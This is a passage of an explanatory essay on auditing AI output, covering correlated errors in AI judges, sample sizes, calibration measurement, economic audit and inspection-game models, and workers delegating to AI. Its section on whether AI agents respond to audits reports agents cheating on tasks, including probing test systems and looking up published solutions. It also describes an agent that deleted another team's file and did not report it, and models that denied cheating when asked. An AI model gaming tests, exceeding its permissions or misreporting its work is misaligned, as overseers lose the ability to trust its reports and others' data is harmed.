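Losing half of the catches is a plausible assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both erred agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others against its own answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker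 models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. If each judge errs 8% of the time, this correlation implies that when one is wrong, a second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated.

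Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into a number of independent judges with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number of judges. The three leading models count as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and counted as 3.5.

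A panel's accuracy depends on more than how independent its judges are. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel outperformed them.

In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated voters whose errors overlapped to different degrees. Taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the errors were independent, but didn't raise it when they were fully shared. They also report that a checker from another model family adds about seven times as much as asking the same model again, although other measures in the same table are hard to reconcile with this. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different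 companies shared about as many errors as different Gemini models did. Asking another company's model may therefore be better than asking the same model again, but it doesn't make the second opinion independent.

Using a different type of AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems called decision models at grading work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing doubtful cases from one type of judge to the other gained little. In a two-step system like that of Kiyani and colleagues, the second check needs to make its errors on different answers from the first.

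A model can identify an error and still use it in its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources. The models more readily accepted mistakes they were already prone to make than unfamiliar ones. In one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggestion when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when solving the problem. A user is therefore safer reading the check's verdict than assuming the final answer reflects it.

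Checkers do better with evidence from outside the model. OpenAI has an AI system review every proposed change to its own code. It reports that the reviewer found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run programs. A crash is evidence of an error even if no model found one by reading the code.

Shared errors can also distort summaries of many sources. Kuhle imagines an AI that summarizes a large literature by reporting the majority view on a yes-or-no question. A share s of the papers simply repeats one AI's answer. The rest come from careful authors who are each right with probability a, independently of one another. When the AI is wrong, only a(1 − s) of the papers are right, so the majority is right only if

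s < 1 − 1/(2a).

If careful authors are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 37.5%. Below it, most papers are correct even when the AI is wrong, so the summary is always right. Above it, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is, and every reader then gets the same wrong answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the summary's error rate jumps from zero to 10% at the threshold.

The threshold doubles to 75% if only half of the AI-written papers copy the AI's answer and the rest reach their own. If an AI also referees the papers and favors those that agree with it, the threshold falls, to about 17% when the referee accepts only half of the dissenting papers. If the referee accepts fewer than a quarter of them, the summary repeats the AI's answer even if no author used AI. These results are for an idealized literature, and careful authors who read each other's work would make some of the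 same mistakes.

### How many checks show that errors are rare

If a wrong answer does 1,000 times as much damage as a check costs, a user should stop checking only when the error rate is below 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 checked answers with no errors (roughly three divided by the threshold). An expert review cost $86 in *GDPval*, so 3,000 reviews would cost about $260,000.

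A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers with no errors. After one error, the tester needs about 4,700 answers in total, with no second error, to reach the same conclusion.

If each check finds an error with probability 0.7, the tester needs even more clean results, about 4,300. An AI checker can produce them cheaply, but if it can't detect half of the errors, 3,000 clean results show only that the true error rate is below 0.2%. The tester wouldn't know to double the bound from 0.1% without first measuring what share of errors the checker can't detect.

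### Measuring whether stated confidence is reliable

Wang's *The Verification Tax* derives the minimum number of answers already known to be right or wrong that a tester needs, roughly 1/ε, and how precisely the tester can measure the reliability of a model's stated confidence. If a model states 90% confidence in a group of answers and 80% of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is ten percentage points. *Calibration error* is the average size of this gap over all the model's answers.

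Suppose someone has marked m answers as right or wrong. If they are a random sample, Wang proves that the uncertainty in the measured calibration error shrinks in proportion to

(Lε/m)^(1/3),

where L limits how quickly the gap can change as stated confidence changes. If the tester can instead choose which confidence levels to sample from, it shrinks in proportion to

(ε/m)^(1/2).

If the error rate ε is 2% and L = 1, then, ignoring constant factors, a random sample of 1,000 answers leaves an uncertainty of about 2.7 percentage points, more than the error rate. A chosen sample of the same size leaves about 0.45 points. Reducing the uncertainty to one point takes about 20,000 random answers or 200 chosen ones.

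Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit, which is true when uncertainty is measured relative to the error rate. If the error rate ε falls from 16% to 2%, the uncertainty from 1,000 random answers falls from 5.4 percentage points to 2.7, but rises from about a third of the error rate to more than all of it. A tester who needed only a fixed precision in percentage points would find the better model easier to audit.

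Small groups of users are harder to protect. If a group asks 5% of the questions, a company needs a random sample twenty times as large to measure calibration separately for that group. The company may therefore know that its model's confidence is reliable on average without knowing whether it is reliable for that group.

Measuring ε itself is much easier, and the formulas don't limit how precisely a tester can do it. On a standard test of 14,042 questions, Wang estimates an uncertainty of 0.6 points for accuracy and 2.8 points for calibration error. The formulas also cover only this one measure of calibration, and they assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually with confidence. A model that was reliable at 94% confidence and badly wrong at 95% could violate that assumption. The proof for random samples leaves a small logarithmic factor unsettled.

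Wang also proves that without any answers known to be right or wrong, no method can guarantee a useful estimate of calibration error, however many times it queries the model, because a perfectly calibrated model and a badly overconfident one could produce the same outputs. Wang applies this to AI judges too, but it is a worst-case result, and a judge's opinion of a particular answer can still be useful. In Wang's data, models were usually right more often when they were more confident. The proof assumes that nobody knows how a judge's verdicts relate to the truth, but an organisation can learn this by running strong checks on a sample of the answers the judge has assessed.

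## Audits when someone can gain by cutting corners

The last two sections assumed that the chance of an error, ε, is the same whether or not anyone checks. That assumption fails for suppliers who gain from a shortcut, like the employee of the document-preparation service who pastes in a chatbot's answer. Economists developed the theory of such cases decades ago to study borrowers and taxpayers.

### Why a lender checks only when the borrower defaults

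In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) wanted to explain why many contracts ignore information that both sides would like to use. For example, a bond pays a fixed amount however well the firm does, unless it goes bankrupt, and many insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. If both sides could see the outcome for free, a borrower who dislikes risk would rather pay more in good years and less in bad ones.

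In Townsend's model, only the borrower sees what a project has earned. The lender can verify the true figure, which always gives an accurate result but uses up resources. Townsend takes this cost out of the borrower's earnings, while in later versions the lender usually pays it. The difference matters little, because the loan terms can shift the cost from one side to the other. Before the project starts, the two sides agree which outcomes will lead to verification and what the borrower will pay after each outcome.

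Suppose a contract requires a payment of 80 if the project earns more than 150, and 60 if it earns between 100 and 150, with no verification in either case. A borrower who has earned 180 will claim to have earned 120 and pay 60. Townsend proves that the payment must therefore be the same for all unverified outcomes. Borrowers must also be willing to request verification when the contract requires it. If the fixed payment is 80 and verification costs the borrower 10, a verified borrower must owe less than 70, or they would pay the 80 instead.

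The best contract requires verification only when the borrower's earnings fall below a cut-off. Verification allows the borrower to pay less than the fixed amount, which helps most when earnings are low. In that case, the borrower defaults, submits to verification and pays less. Otherwise, the borrower pays the fixed amount and nobody looks at the accounts. This is a debt contract in which bankruptcy serves as the audit. In an insurance policy, the fixed payment is the premium and the cut-off corresponds to the deductible.

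This result assumes that the contract has the lender verify each outcome either always or never. Townsend shows that random verification can do better. If the lender always verifies claims of low earnings, a successful borrower who lies is certain to lose everything. This threat is stronger than necessary, so the lender could verify such claims a little less often and the borrower would still tell the truth. Townsend calls this a major criticism of the non-random scheme and mentions that bank inspections and tax audits already use random checks.

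### Random audits and rewards for honesty

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out how a principal should use random audits to extract money from someone whose wealth is unknown. Their earlier working paper, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (1985), presents the principal as the US tax authority. The principal chooses what people pay before an audit, how likely an audit is, and what they pay after it. Someone caught lying can lose at most everything they have.

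Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, give explicit formulas for the audit probabilities. Suppose people have an income of 40, 80 or 120, and the authority wants to collect an average of 40, 64 and 76 from the three groups. The formulas lead to this scheme:

| Reported income | Audit probability | Payment without an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report | Average payment |
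|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 10% | 71.1 | 0 | 64 |
| 120 | 0% | 76 | No audits | 76 |

Nobody gains by lying. A person with an income of 80 who reports 40 has a 60% chance of losing all 80 and a 40% chance of paying only 40. The average loss is 64, the same as for telling the truth. A person with 120 who reports 80 loses an average of 76, which is also the same as for telling the truth, and would lose more on average by reporting 40.

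If the authority had to audit each kind of report either always or never, it could collect these amounts only by auditing every report of 40 or 80. If the three groups were the same size, that would be two-thirds of all reports, compared with 23% under the random scheme.

The lowest reported incomes need the most audits because everyone who earns more is tempted to report them. In other settings, the tempting report may be a high one. A contractor who bills by the hour gains by overstating the hours, so a client should check the largest bills most closely.

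The scheme also rewards honesty, because an honest person who reports 80 pays nothing if audited. Liars can't collect this reward, so it lets the authority charge more to people it doesn't audit, which makes a false report of 80 less attractive. If honest people paid 64 with or without an audit, the authority would have to audit 21% of these reports instead of 10%. Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that, under very general conditions, random audits and rewards for honest reporters are also optimal for a government that wants to redistribute income. Their analysis also applies to insurance claims.

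In the Los Angeles Times' *Reward for Truth on a 1040 Could Pay, Study Finds*, Border acknowledged that Congress might think it unfair to reward only the truth-tellers who happened to be audited. He also stressed that the model contains no honest taxpayers, since everyone in it lies whenever lying pays. The model's principal wants as much money as possible, so in the example it takes the whole income of the poorest group.

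Many principals can neither fine nor reward the people who report to them. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) considers such a principal, who must decide whether to adopt a policy using reports from people who favor or oppose it. Each person can either vote, which counts for a preset amount, or make a specific claim, which the principal discounts by the cost of checking it. The principal checks a claim only if it changes the decision.

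Suppose a vote in favor counts as 20, and a department instead claims that the policy is worth 50. If checking the claim costs 10, that is subtracted and the claim counts as 40. If the other reports add up to −30, the claim changes the decision from no to yes, so the principal checks it. If they add up to 5, the decision would have been yes anyway, so the principal doesn't need to check it. The only penalty for a department caught lying is that the decision goes against it.

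### How often an audit must happen to deter someone

The employee with the chatbot faces a simpler choice than the taxpayer. Suppose the shortcut saves time worth g = $10. An employee whom the manager catches has to redo the work, which cancels the $10 gain, and also pays a penalty of P = $40, perhaps through a smaller bonus. If the manager audits a share q of files and always recognises a shortcut, the employee's average gain from taking one is

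(1 − q)g − qP.

The shortcut doesn't pay when q(g + P) ≥ g, or

q ≥ g/(g + P).

In this case, the manager has to audit 20% of files. At that rate, an employee who takes five shortcuts saves $10 on four of them and loses $40 on the fifth, so the employee gains nothing overall.

If an audit catches a shortcut only with probability η, the required share rises to g/(η(g + P)).

| Penalty P | Audits needed with η = 1 | With η = 0.7 | With η = 0.3 |
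|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $10 | 50% | 71% | Cannot deter |
| $40 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| $90 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| $490 | 2% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

A large enough penalty makes audits almost unnecessary. Townsend similarly noticed that if borrowers fear destitution enough, a tiny chance of verification keeps them honest. In practice, though, employees have a limited amount to lose, and a small contractor facing a ruinous fine may close down instead of paying it. Large penalties also hurt honest people if audits sometimes wrongly flag good work.

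When the penalty is limited, the manager can offer a bonus B for each file that passes an audit. Anyone taking a shortcut then risks both the penalty and the loss of the bonus, so the share of files the manager must audit falls to g/(g + P + B). With a $50 bonus and perfect audits, that share falls from 20% to 10%. The manager pays an average of $5 per file in bonuses, but might recover some of this through lower basic pay.

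Unreliable checks are a more serious problem. When η is below g/(g + P), even auditing every file won't deter the employee. This could easily happen if the manager audits by asking the same chatbot that the employee copied from, since it may repeat its own mistakes.

At an audit rate of exactly 20%, the employee does equally well with or without the shortcut, and might still take it. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) design audits for the worst case, in which indifferent people do whatever hurts the principal most. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Applicants can understate what they own, and the agency can afford to audit only some of them.

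In this model, people can make several different false claims, and everyone who lies picks the most profitable one. Auditing one claim more often achieves little if another false claim is still more profitable. A good policy therefore sets the audit probabilities so that all the tempting lies are about equally unprofitable. It may also let some people lie if deterring them would cost more than it saved.

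Sometimes no policy is exactly optimal. In an example from Das and colleagues, a false claim pays 1 more than the truth, and the penalty is 4. If the principal audits exactly 25% of these claims, everyone might lie. Any higher rate deters lying, but a slightly lower rate that is still above 25% would do the same with fewer audits. Das and colleagues also prove that larger penalties and cheaper audits never make the principal or society worse off. They assume that an audit never leads to a false accusation, and the result might not hold without that assumption.

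### When the principal cannot commit to auditing

These schemes require the principal to commit to auditing even when an audit is no longer worth its cost. If the audits deter everyone, they find nothing, and a principal who expects to find nothing would rather save the money. Persico and Sahuguet (2012) point out that nobody is caught under the best policy a principal can commit to, so auditors rewarded for what they find would not follow it.

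If the manager can't commit in advance to a rate of checking, the manager and the employee are playing an inspection game. Suppose the manager earns nothing from fines, a check costs c, and catching a shortcut avoids a loss of L = $400. If the employee never cuts corners, the manager has no reason to check. But if the manager never checks, the employee should always cut corners, and then the manager should check everything.

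The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. Let x be the probability that the employee cuts corners. Checking saves the manager xL on average and costs c, so the manager is willing to check some files and skip others only when

x = c/L.

The employee is willing to cut corners on some files but not others when the manager checks g/(g + P) of them, or 20%. The table compares a manager who pays $20 to check a file with one who pays $60.

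| | Check costs $20 | Check costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts without commitment | 5% | 15% |
| Manager's average loss per file | $20 | $60 |
| Shortcuts with commitment | Almost none | Almost none |
| Manager's average cost per file | Just over $4 | Just over $12 |

A manager who commits to keep auditing and one who doesn't both audit about 20% of files, but the first loses 80% less, because the employee knows that the audits will continue even when they find nothing. The second manager's loss includes both the checks and the shortcuts that go undetected.

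In the inspection game, a larger penalty doesn't reduce shortcuts. If P rises from $40 to $90, the manager needs to check only half as many files, but the first employee still cuts corners 5% of the time and the second 15%. These rates depend on the manager's costs and losses, which determine when checking is worthwhile. The rates fall somewhat if the manager keeps the fines. With a $40 fine, each catch is then worth $440, so the first employee cuts corners 4.5% of the time. Imperfect checks raise the rate to c/(ηL), which for η = 0.7 is 7% for the first employee and 21% for the second.

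Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, in *The Tax Compliance Game*, argue for treating tax enforcement as an interaction between the taxpayer and the authority. They cite an estimate that Americans failed to report 10–15% of their taxable income. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, proposes that a government can solve the commitment problem by delegating audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. The government can then achieve as much as it could with full commitment. Similarly, an office manager could hire an outside reviewer to check a fixed number of randomly chosen files, and pay for each check instead of each mistake found.

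The inspection game also implies that principals whose checks are expensive can receive worse work. Suppose the document-preparation service serves housing charities, which can check a file for $20, and individual tenants, who can check one for $60. If the service knows which kind of client it has, it will cut corners on 5% of the charities' files and 15% of the tenants'. A client whose checks cost more than $400 would never check, so the service would cut corners on all of that client's files.

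If the service can't tell its clients apart, it has to treat them all the same. Suppose half are charities. When the service cuts corners on 5% of files, tenants don't find it worthwhile to check, but charities are willing to check 40% of theirs. This makes the overall audit rate 20%, which is enough to restrain the service, and the tenants get the same 5% rate without checking anything. But if fewer than 20% of clients were charities, they could not check enough files to restrain the service, and it would cut corners on 15% of all files.

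These figures follow from the assumptions and are not evidence that real suppliers behave this way. Some employees would work carefully even if nobody checked, and a firm that depends on repeat customers could lose more than a single penalty. But a supplier can often guess whether a client is able to check, for instance by seeing whether a lawyer signed the order.

### Paying for results when the model is hidden

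A client who can't observe how an AI vendor works can still pay for good results. Vendors often charge by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, argue that this pricing rewards an agent for producing more text than a task needs and for secretly using a weaker model to save money. They study a contract that pays the agent a share r of the value of its work, measured by accuracy. The agent chooses between a cheap model and a strong one and decides how many tokens to use, and the client can't observe either choice.

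More tokens raise a model's accuracy toward a maximum, M, with diminishing returns. An agent starts using a model only if its share is larger than some minimum, τ, which is higher for models with expensive tokens. At larger shares, it uses enough tokens to reach an accuracy of

M(1 − τ/r).

Suppose M = 60% and τ = 4% for the cheap model, while M = 90% and τ = 9% for the strong one. Sreenivas and Larson's formulas then give these results, with a perfectly accurate result worth 100 to the client before paying the agent:

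| Agent's share | Model the agent uses | Accuracy | Value the client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 48% | 38 |
| 30% | Cheap | 52% | 36 |
| 42% | Strong | 71% | 41 |
| 60% | Strong | 77% | 31 |

The agent switches to the strong model at a share of about 42%. Raising the share from 20% to 30% makes the client worse off, because the agent keeps using the cheap model and accuracy barely improves. Raising it to 42% makes the client better off than any smaller share would. A client who tried a modest increase and saw little improvement might wrongly conclude that paying more doesn't help.

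Sreenivas and Larson estimated the accuracy curves for six pairs of openly available models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then had simple learning algorithms play the client and the agent. The algorithms settled close to the predicted contracts, but they were designed to seek the highest payoff, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would respond to payment.

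The contract also assumes that the client can measure accuracy at no cost. If measuring it is expensive, the client could check a random fifth of the jobs and pay five times the share on those. An agent that cares only about its average income would have the same reason to do good work, though a small vendor might object to the uneven income.

### Do AI agents respond to audits?

The threat of an audit can deter the employee who pastes in a language model's answer, or the vendor who chose the model, because they have something to lose. It doesn't reduce the model's honest errors, and the model has no money for a penalty to take.

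AI agents do sometimes cheat, though. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

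The highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest, even though the models faced the same tasks and the same chance of being caught. If they were strategic in the way the inspection game assumes, their rates should be similar. The difference is not only between companies, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The cheating rate looks more like ε, a property of each model that probably depends on its training. But Gray Swan compares different models rather than different audit rates, so these results don't show whether a particular model would cheat less if it expected more audits.

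Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that a model that cheats when the stakes are low may cause larger problems when they are higher. This would make sense if cheating were a habit, but a purely strategic agent might cheat on small tasks and behave well on important ones, where people check more often and penalties are larger.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, came closer to testing deterrence. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, 37% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and stricter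 instructions made four models cheat more.

The models may have responded to the threat, or the list may have clarified what counted as cheating. Automatic failure removes the gain from cheating but adds no further penalty, so P is zero. In theory, it would deter a strategic agent only if detection were certain. The large drop therefore suggests that many models were following clearer instructions rather than weighing the risk of being caught. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system, and a strategic agent might also switch shortcuts this way.

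Some agents also conceal what they have done, as strategic reporters would. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor substitute for inspecting its work.

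Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested audits directly with two agents based on an older model, GPT-4.1. One played a trader proposing deals, and the other a risk manager who could audit the trader's claims. The trader gained if a deal was approved and paid a penalty if an audit found that the deal broke the rules. Few bad deals won approval, however often audits took place and however large the trader's temptation. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that random audits deter deception, but since approvals of bad deals were rare at every audit rate, the cause may have been something else, such as the manager's rule of rejecting doubtful deals that came without checkable claims. When the trader couldn't submit such claims, that rule made approvals of acceptable but borderline deals collapse.

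Penalties might influence a model more reliably during training. If training gives a reward of g for an undetected shortcut and a penalty of P for a detected one, shortcuts earn a positive average reward unless qη(g + P) is at least g. The same deterrence condition then applies to what the model learns rather than to any calculation it makes while working. Checks that miss certain kinds of cheating could also train the model to favor those kinds.

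Audits can also influence which model a vendor chooses. Suppose a client audits 20% of jobs and fines the vendor $40 for each case of cheating it finds. If Gray Swan's rates applied to these jobs, a vendor using Gemini 3.8 Flash would pay an average of about $5 per job in fines, compared with about 6 cents for one using GPT-6.2 Astra. The vendor would have a reason to pay up to about $5 more per job for the model that cheats less, even if the threat of a fine doesn't change how either model behaves.

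## Workers who check on an employer's behalf

The employee who pasted in a chatbot's answer took a shortcut that the manager wanted to prevent, but many employers now want their staff to use AI and rely on them to check its output. The worker then puts in the effort of each check, c, while the employer bears most of the damage from a missed error, D. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models what a rational worker does in this position.

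### What the worker gains and the employer loses

The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and pass on the result unchecked, or give it to the AI and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. Workers differ in *execution efficiency*, β, which is how little effort they need to do the task by hand, and in *checking skill*, α, which is how many of the AI's errors they catch for a given amount of effort.

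Let w be the probability that the worker gets the task right by hand, and h the cost of doing it that way. The worker's expected payoffs are:

- by hand: wV − (1 − w)D − h
- AI, unchecked: (1 − ε)V − εD
- AI, checked: (1 − ε)V − εD + εη[w(V + D) − h] − c

The third payoff is the second plus the benefit of catching errors, minus the cost of the check. The probability that the AI makes an error and the worker catches it is εη. Redoing the task then costs h and, with probability w, turns a loss of D into a gain of V.

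The employer's payoffs have the same form, but more is at stake for the employer, who also bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort, for instance through higher pay. In the paper's main example, V is 8 for the worker and 14 for the employer, D is 6 for the worker and 12 for the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the effort cost. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Working by hand costs h = 5(1 − β), and using the AI costs nothing. A check of cost c, which can be anything from 0 to 1, catches errors with probability

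η = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αc).

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, and did not measure them in any workplace.

Take a worker with β = 0.5, so that h = 2.5.

| | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 | 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 |

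When the worker delegates without checking, the worker gains an average of 1.1 per task and the employer loses 1.85. Ten more tasks in every hundred go wrong. The worker loses an average of 1.4 per task from these extra failures but saves 2.5 in effort, while the employer loses 2.6 and saves only 0.75.

Would the worker do better still by checking? Catching an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker. The AI gets 35% of tasks wrong, so catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task. The first small amount of effort raises the detection rate by 2α per unit, which makes it worth 2.8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit, and it costs 1. Checking therefore starts to pay when α exceeds 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Above that level, the worker adds effort until a little more would no longer pay for itself, which happens at

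c = (√(5.6α) − 1)/(2α).

The table applies these formulas to workers who all have β = 0.5. The last two columns compare their choice with working by hand.

| Checking skill α | Effort c | Errors caught | Tasks done right | Worker's change | Employer's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% | 66% | +1.11 | −1.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | +1.25 | −0.50 |
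| 0.4 | 0.62 | 33% | 74% | +1.41 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | +1.55 | +0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | +2.03 | +1.73 |

Workers with α between 0.18 and about 0.37 do check, but too little for the employer to benefit. If a worker with α = 0.3 made the maximum effort, c = 1, the employer would gain 0.31 instead of losing 0.50. The worker would be only 0.10 worse off, so the employer could easily pay for the extra effort if it could see how carefully the worker checked. Payment for visible checking is one of the remedies Huang and colleagues test. It would not help much at α = 0.1, where even maximum effort leaves the employer about 1.06 worse off than if the worker had done the task by hand.

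### Why behavior jumps

If the worker gives a share d of tasks to the AI, the average payoff is (1 − d) times the payoff by hand plus d times the payoff with AI. This is a straight line in d, so it is highest at d = 0 or d = 1, and the worker delegates nothing or everything. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy moves d from one extreme to the other if it changes which payoff is larger.

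In the example, the reversal happens at β = 0.72 for workers with little checking skill. At that point, working by hand and the AI's extra failures would each reduce the worker's payoff by 1.4. The worker does every task by hand at β = 0.73 but delegates every task and checks none at β = 0.71. This switch barely changes the worker's payoff but lowers the employer's by about 2.2.

Huang and colleagues show that there are three regimes:

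- Efficient workers with low checking skill work by hand.
- Less efficient workers with low checking skill delegate without checking.
- Workers with enough checking skill delegate and check.

The skill a worker needs depends on β, their efficiency by hand. As β rises from 0 to 0.72, the skill threshold falls from 0.26 to 0.16, because workers who are faster by hand can repair errors more quickly. Above 0.72, the threshold rises, reaching 0.35 at β = 0.8, because for these workers, working by hand is a good alternative to using AI.

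When the worker with β = 0.5 passes α = 0.18, checking starts from zero and grows gradually. A worker with β = 0.8 switches abruptly at α = 0.35 from working by hand to delegating with a fairly thorough check. The employer loses about 0.2 at that point and doesn't break even until α reaches about 0.39. In this narrow range, training a worker to check better makes the employer worse off.

Huang and colleagues assume a straight line, but they also try a curve by adding a cost of 0.1d² for fitting AI into a workflow. Workers with little checking skill then go from delegating nothing at β = 0.72 to delegating everything at β = 0.68. The change is less sudden than with the straight line, but a small difference in ability still produces it.

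### Good checkers gain and poor ones fall behind

Before AI arrives, two workers with β = 0.5 are each worth 6.75 to their employer. With AI, the one with α = 1 is worth 8.48 and the one with α = 0.1 is worth 4.9. Huang and colleagues call this payoff to the employer "worker quality". It counts the effort the employer helps pay for as well as accuracy. At β = 0.5, the employer gains from AI once α passes 0.37, but workers get more tasks right with AI than by hand only when α is above about 0.47.

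AI can also reverse the ranking of two workers. Suppose the employer wants every worker to be worth at least 6.4, the cutoff in the paper's example.

| | Worth to employer by hand | Worth to employer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow worker, good checker (β = 0.2, α = 0.8) | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Fast worker, poor checker (β = 0.7, α = 0.1) | 7.05 | 4.9 |

The slow worker was just below the cutoff and is now well above it, while the fast worker has fallen from above it to below it. The fast worker knows how often the AI is wrong, and delegating is still their best choice given what they stand to gain and lose. If the worker and the employer had the same stakes and costs, AI could never lower the employer's payoff in this model, because the worker would use it only when both gained.

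An employer could try to fix this by penalizing workers more for errors, but the penalty may have to be large. With β = 0.5, the worker prefers working by hand to unchecked delegation only if their own D exceeds 17, more than the employer's loss of 12. A smaller increase would still encourage workers with some skill to check more. The employer in this model judges only results, but audits of how the work was done could target unchecked delegation directly.

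### How better AI can lower the quality of work

More workers delegate when the AI is more accurate. A worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 does tasks by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. When the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates every task without checking the answers, and the share of tasks done right falls from 75% to 70%. The employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2.

Huang and colleagues conclude that better AI widens the range of workers whose work quality falls, if those workers have almost no skill at checking. Their formulas imply that this holds only up to a certain level of AI quality. The table shows workers who can't check at all.

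| AI accuracy | Workers who delegate | Workers whose employer loses | Employer's change at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | β below 0.72 | All who delegate | −1.85 |
| 69% | β below 0.83 | All who delegate | −0.81 |
| 72% | β below 0.92 | β from 0.48 to 0.92 | −0.03 |
| 74% | β below 0.97 | β from 0.83 to 0.97 | +0.49 |
| 75% | Everyone | Nobody | +0.75 |

The range widens until the AI is right about 69% of the time and then narrows. It disappears when the AI is as accurate as the worker, because the employer then saves effort without losing accuracy. The damage also gets smaller for workers who were already delegating. The warning therefore applies mainly to tasks that AI does somewhat worse than the person using it. Fewer such tasks remain as AI improves, though a worker may not know which ones they are.

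### One clinician's X-rays

Huang and colleagues use part of an experiment on chest X-rays, with 33 clinicians and 324 cases, to show how real data could supply the model's parameters. The participants in this part came from a hospital system in Vietnam and received no payment for accuracy (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025, *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*). Each read 60 cases both with and without AI help, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

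Huang and colleagues work through one clinician, for whom they kept 38 cases.

| | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.7% | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Cases right, of 38 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Time used in the model | 172.5 seconds | 0 | 116.8 seconds |

Accuracy is low because a case counts as right only if all 14 findings match the experts' labels.

The clinician's recorded time was longer with AI than without it, so these times don't show a real saving of almost a minute per case. Huang and colleagues reason that part of the time with AI went into using the interface and entering findings, so they subtract an allowance for each case in which the clinician agreed with the AI. The allowance is 172.5 seconds, the clinician's average time for a whole case without AI. That seems generous, and the 116.8 seconds depends on it.

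Huang and colleagues estimate from these figures that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors, with α = 0.11 and β = 0.34. By their model, this clinician should read X-rays without AI. But the 9% depends on a single case, the difference between 14 right and 15. They also left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, which their model doesn't allow for.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this exercise maps data to parameters and does not test the model. In the experiment, the researchers decided when the clinicians saw the AI's output. A test would have to let clinicians choose whether to use the AI and compare their choices with the model's predictions.

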